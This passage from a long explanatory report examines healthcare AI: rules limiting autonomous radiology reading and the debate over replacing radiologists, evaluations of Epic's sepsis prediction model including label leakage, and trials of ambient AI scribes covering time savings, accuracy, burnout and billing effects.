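American rules and insurance policies make it hard to leave the physician out of reading scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. The FDA requires more of autonomous software than of assistive software, including proof that it will reject images it cannot read reliably. Malpractice insurers often exclude coverage for diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm many patients. Mousa mentions the insurer Berkley, whose policy wording includes an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

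Such rules prevent autonomous reading in most American hospitals. They do much less to protect jobs, because a physician who must sign each report can still sign twice as many. Permission alone isn't enough to bring about automation either, as the slow uptake in Europe of Oxipit's program for normal chest X-rays shows.

Payment can also lead hospitals to adopt software that does little good. Medicare began paying extra in 2001 for mammograms read with an early kind of detection software, and by 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of American mammograms. A study of about 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics found that the clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

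### Cheaper reading and the demand for scans

Automation may increase the need for radiologists. If reading gets faster and cheaper, doctors order more scans, and total reading time can rise even though each scan takes less time to read. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

Mousa's evidence comes from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT. In American emergency departments, the typical wait for the report on a discharged patient's X-ray fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60%, and hospitals laid off no radiologists.

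Demand has to grow faster than productivity for this to create work. If the Vancouver gains had applied everywhere and every kind of scan had increased by 60%, the reading hours needed would have changed as follows:

plain X-rays: 1.60 / 1.27 = 1.26

CT: 1.60 / 1.98 = 0.81

Hospitals would have needed 26% more hours for plain X-rays and 19% fewer for CT. Automation can therefore add or remove work, depending on how strongly demand responds for each kind of scan. The growth came partly from the disappearance of film and partly from scanners becoming faster in the same years.

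The paradox is a poor explanation for the growth in scanning over the past ten years, because software cannot have raised demand by making reading cheaper if most departments noticed no saving. The Royal College of Radiologists attributes the growth to an ageing population, new guidelines that call for more imaging, and cautious doctors. English emergency departments ordered twice as many CT scans in 2023/24 as in 2016/17, although attendances per person stayed flat.

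Software seems to add to demand by speeding up scanners. In departments that use it to help take images, more directors reported a heavier workload than a lighter one, and the college suggests that faster scanners produce more scans to report. The American College of Radiology warns that using AI to fill the staffing gap, instead of curbing unnecessary imaging, would be inflationary. Both colleges represent radiologists, but their warning about unnecessary scans goes against their members' interest in more work.

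Most likely, imaging grew over the decade for reasons largely unrelated to AI, and AI saved too little reading time to offset that growth. It is still unclear what will happen once the software saves a lot of time.

### The 2026 case for replacement

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. At a forum on 25 March 2026 he said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", provided hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system* describes his proposal for software to read images first, without a radiologist, and for radiologists to check the ones it flagged as abnormal. Katz expected better access to breast screening and "major savings", because growing demand has made radiologists expensive. He asked the other hospital executives whether there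 was any reason not to push New York State to change its rules.

Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, agreed and said it would be "a game-changer". David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center network, said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his system's software was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. He also called the software "better than human beings". According to *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a post on Rad AI's company blog, he later said he had meant only low-risk patients with essentially negative scans, and that the software was as good as a radiologist in those cases.

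Lubarsky's figure of 3 in 10,000 is less impressive than it sounds, because breast cancer is rare in screening. If 6 women in 1,000 have it, a program that cleared everyone would be wrong only 60 times in 10,000. Still, 3 is far fewer than 60. The figure is also plausible, since radiologists in the German study found about 1 cancer in every 10,000 mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, although that count leaves out cancers that appeared later.

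Katz's proposal is therefore much stronger for screening mammograms than for radiology in general.

### Radiologists' replies

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". He called the executives "confidently uninformed" and said hospitals would cut costs in ways that hurt patients wherever the law allowed it. His warning is reasonable for a program that has to read every kind of scan, but the claim that any attempt would harm patients conflicts with the evidence from screening mammograms and normal chest X-rays.

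Jack Brunner, director of radiology for the Los Angeles County health department, which Katz used to run, questioned the savings from replacing radiologists. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports his talk on 12 April 2026 at the meeting of the American Roentgen Ray Society, a radiologists' association. The department has a budget of $9.2 billion and expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Radiologists' pay is less than 1% of the budget, so replacing all of them would save less than $92 million a year, under 8% of the deficit. Brunner also argued that the technology was not ready and that lawyers, legislators and lobbyists would resist the legal changes.

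Brunner shows that replacing radiologists would not rescue a public health system, but Katz had claimed less than that, and tens of millions of dollars a year would still pay for a lot of care. Brunner also leaves out access. If a clinic cannot find a radiologist, software benefits patients by giving them a result, whether or not it saves money.

### How the work is changing

American radiologists now use AI to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and help summarise reports, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Rad AI sells one of the newer tools, which drafts a report's conclusions from the radiologist's findings, and says it saves close to an hour per shift. In September 2026, WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* covered new "AI-native" practices, which also profit from the software they use and claim to make radiologists more efficient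 and in some cases improve diagnosis.

The British census is a more independent source. The college considers report drafting one of the most promising uses of AI, but only 11% of departments had a tool for it. Of the directors of those departments, 24% said it reduced the workload, the highest share for any use of AI. The census covers roughly 160 departments, so that 24% is about four departments. Departments were more likely to report improved productivity after giving tasks to other staff or hiring administrators (70%) than after introducing AI (28%).

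Some tools save a lot of time on particular tasks. Theodora Potretzke, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with a program she helped develop (The Star, *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, 2025). Yet the clinic had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

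Nobody has directly measured how radiologists use the time they save, but the available figures suggest they read more scans. In the American study of lung clots, each radiologist came to read far more scans a month. British consultants spend about 60% more time on meetings about patients' care than in 2015, and their time for teaching, research and other work outside direct care has fallen from eight hours a week to six. None of these figures shows radiologists spending more time talking to patients.

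The Royal College of Radiologists says that too many scans contribute nothing to a patient's treatment and may delay diagnosis. If software only helps radiologists read more of these scans, patients gain little from the time it saves.

### Projections and signs of a delayed replacement

Official forecasters expect the shortage to continue. The American government expects the country to have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* reports a forecast by the Neiman Institute, the American College of Radiology's research arm. In that forecast, the workforce grows from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055 if training posts stay level, and to 52,591 if they increase. In a later version, which assumes that radiologists keep leaving at the higher post-pandemic rate, the workforce grows by 20.9%. Imaging would grow by 17% to 25%,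 depending on the type of scan. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists expects the estimated shortfall there to reach 40% by 2030.

Small changes in productivity would overturn the American projections. If the number of scans each radiologist reads grew by just 0.7% a year, the same number of radiologists could handle 25% more imaging by 2055. Ned Holman, a radiologist in Alaska quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*, doubts any 30-year forecast because nobody knows how technology or law will affect the supply. The British projection is harder to overturn because scanning there is growing much faster than the workforce.

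If replacement is only delayed, productivity should change before the number of radiologists does. Reports per hour would rise faster than the number of scans, without more errors. Employers would then fill vacancies quickly, pay would stop rising, and hospitals would begin to leave posts empty when radiologists retired. About a fifth of British consultants are due to retire by 2030, so a department could shrink considerably without dismissing anyone.

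Current American pay and vacancies suggest the opposite. A British hiring freeze is harder to interpret, because hospitals would stop recruiting whether they were short of money or needed fewer radiologists. The fall in American applicants is also ambiguous. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that fear of AI may put students off, which would make the shortage worse even if the fear proved wrong.

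A change in payment rules would be a clearer sign. If Medicare agreed to pay for a normal mammogram or chest X-ray that no physician had read, American hospitals would have a direct financial reason to do what Katz proposes.

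## Sepsis alerts: a task whose right answer is disputed

Unlike radiology software, which interprets a finished image, a sepsis alert forecasts what will happen to a patient whose condition changes by the hour. Clinicians disagree about exactly what it should forecast.

Sepsis develops when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Software could help by recalculating every patient's risk every 15 minutes from the vital signs, blood results and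 nursing notes in the electronic record, which staff could not do by hand.

### Three definitions of one illness

No single test confirms sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who has evaluated sepsis software at the University of Michigan, says that "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not". He thinks doctors can be certain afterwards, but even then the answer depends on the definition. American hospitals and researchers commonly use three:

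- Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection. Researchers infer the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and cultures (laboratory tests for microbes).
- SEP-1, the basis for Medicare's quality reporting, requires at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast heart rate, together with organ dysfunction.
- The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track the illness, requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

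Dutta and colleagues applied all three to 198,494 visits to nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. A sepsis program was running, but clinicians did not see its scores. The last two columns assume a cut-off that balances sensitivity against specificity.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | Area under the curve | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Median warning before onset |
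|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Every row describes the same software tested on the same patients, and a vendor could truthfully advertise any of them. The program has its highest area under the curve, which reflects how well its scores rank patients, when predicting SEP-1 sepsis. But its flags are most often right under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition classifies more than twice as many patients as having sepsis.

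The time of onset matters as much as the number of cases, because it determines whether an alert counts as early. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians were shown descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. If the same gap applied at Mass General Brigham, a typical "early" alert would come more than three hours after a clinician would have wanted to start treatment. The result suggests that developers are training software to predict the wrong moment, although clinicians reading a case description may be quicker to suspect sepsis than those on a busy ward.

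Sepsis-3 also depends on what clinicians do. If nobody orders a culture or antibiotics for a patient with sepsis, the records show no case, and missing it does not count against the software. An alert can also affect whether a patient meets the definition. If it prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient with failing kidneys, that patient may then qualify, which would make the alert count as correct.

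### Label leakage

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. At 10:15 the software recalculates the patient's risk, and the score jumps and triggers an alert because an antibiotic order is one of its inputs. At 11:00 a blood test shows organ damage and the patient meets the definition of sepsis. The alert would count as predicting sepsis 45 minutes early, even though the doctor already suspected it.

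This is label leakage, the same fault as in the program that predicts death after staff have switched off the ventilator. The risk is particularly high with sepsis because treatment often begins before the formal diagnosis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that in 85% of hospital stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

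The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was especially prone to leakage. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its developers identified sepsis from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which is least useful for patients whose sepsis they overlook.

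### The Michigan evaluations

In 2021 Singh and his colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their definition of sepsis was closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

At the hospital's alert setting, the software flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. The software missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

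Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that each hospital must tune the model to its own needs (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher cut-off would have reduced the false alarms, but the software, which already missed two-thirds of the cases, would then have missed more.

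The software flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts. Epic also argued, more convincingly, that clinicians might otherwise have missed these patients. Whether the alerts are worth checking depends on how long each one takes to check and how many of the 183 would have done better with earlier treatment, and the study measured neither.

Kamran and colleagues then tested the model directly for leakage, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated its performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

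| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model therefore ranked patients no better than guessing would have.

Leakage does not explain the whole decline. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders. Its area under the curve fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the decline in Epic's model may therefore have occurred because sepsis is hard to predict from the little information available early in a hospital stay.

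The method may also have pushed the result below 0.5. The researchers used each patient's highest score. Patients without sepsis typically stayed 86 hours, which gave them more chances of a high score than patients with sepsis, who met the criteria after about five hours. Even so, a model that doctors could rely on to find overlooked patients should have done much better.

### The second version

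Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 instead of by billing codes. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

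Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The new version's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the new version's still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. This is strong evidence that Epic has fixed most of the leakage.

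Dutta and colleagues likewise conclude that performance did not fall significantly before treatment, but in their results the area under the curve for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when only the scores from before the first lactate order were used. The new version's inputs still include records of the medicines given, so hospitals should keep testing for leakage.

Performance also varies between hospitals. In the study by Wong and colleagues, one hospital system needed a cut-off score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. The software did worst at the two systems made up only of large specialist hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports a similar pattern for the first version, which did worse where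 more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

The software is also unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting these cases as missed would reduce the sensitivity from 60% to 42%. Many of the excluded patients probably did not need an alert, since within an hour of arriving they met a definition of sepsis based on doctors' orders.

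### The burden of false alarms

Better prediction has not removed the false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. At the balanced cut-off in the study by Dutta and colleagues, the software would have flagged 21% of all visits. Averaged over the study's 168 days, that is about 28 flagged patients a day at an average hospital, 25 of them without sepsis. No cut-off had a positive predictive value above 50%.

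Even these figures count each patient only once, while the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston, first by patient and then hour by hour. Counted by patient, the area under the curve was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked at each hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the area under the curve was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

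The second calculation is closer to a clinician's experience, because a doctor has to decide what to do about each alert when it appears. The first also favours the software, since patients without sepsis typically left within five hours and had little time to set off a false alarm. But Tufts used the general version of the model without training it on local patients. At the four systems that had trained it, Wong and colleagues found an area under the curve of 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored each prediction over a 12-hour period.

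Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the area under the curve to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms suppressed later alerts about the same patients as sepsis approached. Silencing reduces interruptions, but a hospital should check which alerts it suppresses.

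### Do patients do better?

A before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after an alert based on Epic's model was introduced. Dutta and colleagues describe it as the only study to show a potential improvement in outcomes with this model, but consider it highly vulnerable to bias. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that pays more attention to sepsis also diagnoses milder cases, which can lower the death rate even if care doesn't improve.

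Diagnosing more mild cases can by itself make sepsis mortality appear to fall. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients a year, of whom 20 die. After it installs an alert, doctors also diagnose 25 milder cases, of whom one dies. Recorded mortality falls from 20% to 16.8%, although the same people would have died without the alert. The dispute over how to define sepsis therefore affects studies of outcomes as well as studies of accuracy.

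Other programs have more favourable evidence. In 2022 Adams, Henry and colleagues published a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which asks clinicians to confirm its alerts. Patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours had an 18.7% lower adjusted risk of dying in hospital than patients whose alerts were not confirmed in that time.

Both groups had the software, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones rather than TREWS with ordinary care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of confounding, because clinicians probably respond faster on better-staffed shifts and to patients who are more obviously ill or clearly infected. Good staffing would make the software seem more effective than it is, while faster responses to the sickest patients would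 make it seem less effective.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If each hour's delay raises mortality by 4%, an 18.7% reduction would require treating patients about five hours earlier. That is possible if some teams ignored the alert, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

The same review describes a before-and-after study that found a 17% relative reduction in mortality with a deep-learning program. The researchers estimated how many patients would have died without the program, allowing for the mix of patients, the season and existing trends. This is a better comparison than the one for TREWS, although something else may have changed at the hospital at the same time.

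Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but there are few of them and their results conflict. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues in which patients monitored by software had shorter stays and lower mortality, and a study by Scott and colleagues that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. In a Thai trial described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. Faster antibiotics could plausibly reduce deaths, but this result does not show that they did.

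### Nurses who make the alerts work

The results may conflict partly because an alert can help a patient only if somebody responds to it. At Duke University, nurses had to relay alerts from a program called Sepsis Watch to the treating teams and persuade them to act. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Madeleine Clare Elish showing that the program's efficacy depended heavily on this work.

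The software created this new clinical role. Ghassemi and colleagues expected automation to give staff more time with patients, but here it gave nurses another task. The task takes skill, because a nurse has to judge whether an alert is credible and then convince a doctor who may have just examined the patient and seen nothing wrong.

At ten minutes per patient, a nurse would need more than four and a half hours to check the 28 patients flagged each day at an average Mass General Brigham hospital. A hospital that bought the software without paying for those hours could not expect the same results as one that paid for them. McCradden and colleagues compare software to a drug, which works only at the right dose and in the right patients, and argue that researchers should evaluate the software together with the practices around it.

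### What a trial would need

An accurate alert helps a patient only if it arrives before the doctor would have acted anyway, the doctor responds, and earlier treatment changes the outcome. The area under the curve measures none of this, nor does it measure the harm from unnecessary antibiotics and from staff attending to false alarms instead of other patients. A mediocre program could still be worthwhile if it found a few patients whom everyone had overlooked, as Epic argued about the 183 patients at Michigan. Ghassemi and colleagues had already recommended measuring outcomes for this kind of clinical support, as opposed to task automation.

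A trial would have to count deaths among all patients, because counting only those diagnosed with sepsis would bring back the problem of milder cases. It would also have to be very large. Of the 227,091 visits that Wong and colleagues studied, 1,631 ended in a hospital death, 755 of them among patients with sepsis. If an alert prevented one in twenty of the sepsis deaths, it would save 38 lives in a group of that size, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 57 deaths between two such groups. Detecting the benefit reliably would take at least two million visits in each group.

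Few hospital systems could run such a trial alone, but Epic's customers together have enough patients. Hospitals that depend on their alerts, as the four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues did, may refuse to switch them off. Epic could instead randomise the order in which organisations still using the first version change to the second. Every hospital would keep its alerts, but the trial would show only whether the second version saves more lives than the first, not whether either is better than no alert.

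## Writing the visit note: whether saved time reaches patients

The note a doctor writes after a clinic visit has no single correct version, because two good doctors who saw the same patient would write it differently. Clinicians also disagree about which patients have sepsis, but each definition of sepsis gives a yes or no answer.

Health systems have been quick to adopt software for the job anyway. *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), cites a survey in which every large American health system had adopted AI tools for clinical documentation. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) reports that documentation takes American physicians an average of 2.3 hours for every 8 hours of patient care. By comparison, the heart measurement that software took over from sonographers took two minutes.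 If automation is going to give staff more time with patients, as Ghassemi and colleagues predicted, automating documentation should do so.

### From conversation to signed note

An ambient scribe is a program that records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts a note from it. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how Stanford's emergency department uses one. The clinician starts the recording in a phone app. Within minutes after the recording ends, a draft fills four sections of the electronic record: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The clinician then edits the draft. Another section records that the patient knew about the recording and that the clinician reviewed the text.

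Most such programs use speech recognition to turn the sound into a transcript, then a large language model to turn the transcript into a note. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a version that Singapore General Hospital built itself. This version identifies the speaker and the language word by word, so it can follow a consultation that switches between English and Mandarin.

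The recording contains all the information needed for only part of the note. Patients usually describe their symptoms aloud, but if a doctor listens to a chest in silence, the software has no findings to transcribe. The recording also lacks any diagnosis the doctor considered and dismissed without mentioning it.

### Scoring a note

A draft note can omit something, include something nobody said, or attribute information to the wrong person. If a patient mentions her mother's stroke, the draft might list a stroke in the patient's own history. The clinician can see an invented or misattributed statement on the page, but has to remember what was left out to notice an omission.

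Nobody has good figures for how often these errors occur. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), physicians reported seeing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" on average, or about 2.7 on a five-point scale. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* lists omissions and wrong pronouns as the most common errors. These ratings include only the errors that physicians noticed.

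The US Government Accountability Office, in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), found few independent studies of accuracy and noted that some products do not keep the recording or transcript, so a hospital cannot check the notes later. A study at a Melbourne hospital, *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, used a more suitable design, collecting the transcript, the uncorrected draft and the final note for each visit. Comparing the three can show what the software got wrong and what the clinician failed to fix.

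*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports the average scores a language model gave 7,966 notes from a trial at the University of Wisconsin. On what appears to be a five-point scale, the notes scored 4.99 for comprehensibility and 4.90 for organisation, but 4.44 for accuracy and 3.97 for synthesis (how well they drew the information together).

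The notes were therefore better written than they were accurate, which makes errors harder to spot. The average accuracy score of 4.44 also doesn't show how serious the errors were. It could mean that 56% of notes lost one point each, or that 14% got the lowest possible score and the rest were perfect. The reported spread of scores lies between those extremes. A language model may also miss the kinds of mistakes that another language model makes.

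### The randomised trials

The UCLA and Wisconsin trials both appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its competitor Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial lasted two months.

Nabla users' average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while the control group's fell by 18 seconds. After adjustment, Nabla users saved 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users saved 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. The two products' confidence intervals overlap widely, so the trial does not establish that Nabla saves more time than DAX.

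Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla's net saving of 23 seconds per note came entirely from the visits where physicians used it, they saved about 78 seconds on each of those. But the total saving across a physician's roughly 34 weekly visits was about 13 minutes.

The Wisconsin trial had 66 clinicians, 48 of them physicians, who had agreed to try a program from the company Abridge. They received it in three randomly chosen groups of 22, starting in weeks 1, 7 and 13 of the 24-week trial. Those still waiting served as the comparison group. Clinicians used the program for a median of 71% of notes, a much higher rate than at UCLA. Time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day.

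Reports of the trial also mention a saving of 30 minutes a day. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes this as documentation time, but Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* describes it as a reduction in work outside working hours. The investigators found that converting the usage data to a standard day had created some extreme values. When they excluded the top 3% of observations, the after-hours saving shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

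The effect on burnout was larger. Burnout scores in Wisconsin fell by 20%, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Cheng (2026) notes in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* that professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, did not improve significantly.

At UCLA, work exhaustion on a scale of 0 to 4 fell by 0.32 points more with DAX than in the control group, and by 0.23 points more with Nabla, though the Nabla difference could be due to chance. DAX users reported at least as much relief as Nabla users while saving almost no time. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing from memory, and Wisconsin clinicians described a lower mental load in interviews. But everyone in both trials knew whether they had the software, and people pleased with a new tool may answer questions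 about their work more positively.

In a third trial, at Duke University, 160 clinicians tried two scribes (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing ambient scribes*). One product saved about three minutes a day more than the other, and after-hours work hardly differed between them. Burnout fell with both, but the trial had no group using neither product, so it cannot show how much of that fall the software caused.

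*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty. Its interval for the average effect ranges from a large saving to a moderate increase in time.

### Where the minutes go

Rotenstein and colleagues had enough data to examine what clinicians did with the saved time. They compared changes in working patterns over the same months between 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe at five American academic centres and 6,772 who did not. At four of the centres clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results.

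For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes (10%) on documentation, but their total time in the electronic record fell by only 13 minutes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work in the record, such as checking notes, answering patients' messages and handling test results. After-hours work fell by 3 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

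Clinicians with a scribe also saw 0.49 more patients a week, on top of about 28. If visits last 30 minutes, 28 visits take 14 hours, in which the scribe saves about 24 minutes of record time. Half an extra visit takes 15 minutes, roughly three-fifths of the saving. The fraction is the same for any length of visit. The estimates of extra visits and saved time both have wide margins of error, but they suggest that much of the saved time went to seeing more patients.

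Primary care may be different. Clinicians there spent 25 fewer minutes in the record per eight scheduled hours, but neither their number of visits nor their after-hours work changed significantly. Most of those 25 minutes must therefore have gone to something else during the working day. Some may have gone to conversation with patients, which a log of computer use does not measure.

Other studies suggest that patients get more attention during the visit, even if the visit is no longer. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a study of simulated primary care visits, documentation took up 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, while the visits did not get significantly shorter. That would leave much more of each visit for the patient. However, this 69% reduction in documentation's share of the visit is far larger than the 10%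 saving at the five centres, so real clinics probably gain much less.

In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, 263 clinicians in six health systems reported paying more focused attention to patients after 30 days with a scribe, but the study had no control group. Wisconsin patients also told researchers that their clinicians seemed more present and explained things more clearly. The researchers had invited 856 patients and interviewed 20, who may have been unusually interested in the subject.

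An extra appointment also benefits a patient, though a different one, and the clinician gains less from it. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes a commentary warning that health systems "risk squandering the benefits of time savings" if they justify the cost of scribes by adding visits. The commentary argues that keeping clinicians from leaving also has financial value. But hospital managers can count extra visits much more easily than prevented resignations.

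### Higher bills for the same visit

Scribes can also raise a clinic's revenue without extra visits. American insurers pay more for office visits billed at a higher level of complexity, and the note has to support the level the clinic bills. A more thorough note can therefore justify a higher charge for the same care.

PHTI reports that after one hospital system introduced a scribe, its level 4 visits with established patients rose 7% and its level 5 visits, the most complex, rose 5%. Revenue rose an average of $1,004 per provider per month. The figures come from a report on the financial returns from one vendor's product, so they are probably better than most customers should expect.

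Rotenstein and colleagues estimated a gain of only $167 a month at Medicare's rates. Half an extra visit a week is about two a month, so the gain works out at $79 per extra visit, roughly what Medicare pays for an ordinary visit. The extra visits could therefore explain the whole gain without any change in how clinics billed for each visit.

People in the industry seem less doubtful. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson institute, told STAT that investors, insurers and providers said in private that "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity" (Trang, 2026), meaning the complexity of the care that clinics bill for. The accounting firm PwC expects medical costs in American employers' health plans to rise by 9% next year, and Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the firm counts scribes and related software among the largest causes.

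A Blue Cross Blue Shield study put the added cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025, according to *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026). The figure covers billing software in general, not just scribes, and insurers have an interest in a high number. The software companies blame the billing system rather than their products, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (LaPointe, 2026).

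Some of the additional billing may be correct. In Wisconsin, professional coders compared the notes with the diagnoses on the final bills for a sample of 6,110 visits. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10 for agreement, compared with 5.94 for notes written without it. Clinics may have been undercharging because busy doctors left things out. Even when a higher bill is accurate, though, a patient who pays a percentage of the charge pays more for the same visit.

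Some insurers have begun to respond to higher billing by using algorithms to lower claims that look too high for the note or for comparable clinics, a practice called downcoding. Several have paused or withdrawn such policies after opposition from doctors and state regulators, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI. PHTI warns that broad payment cuts would also reduce income at clinics without scribes, which did not contribute to the billing increase and are more often small, rural or independent.

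### From author to editor

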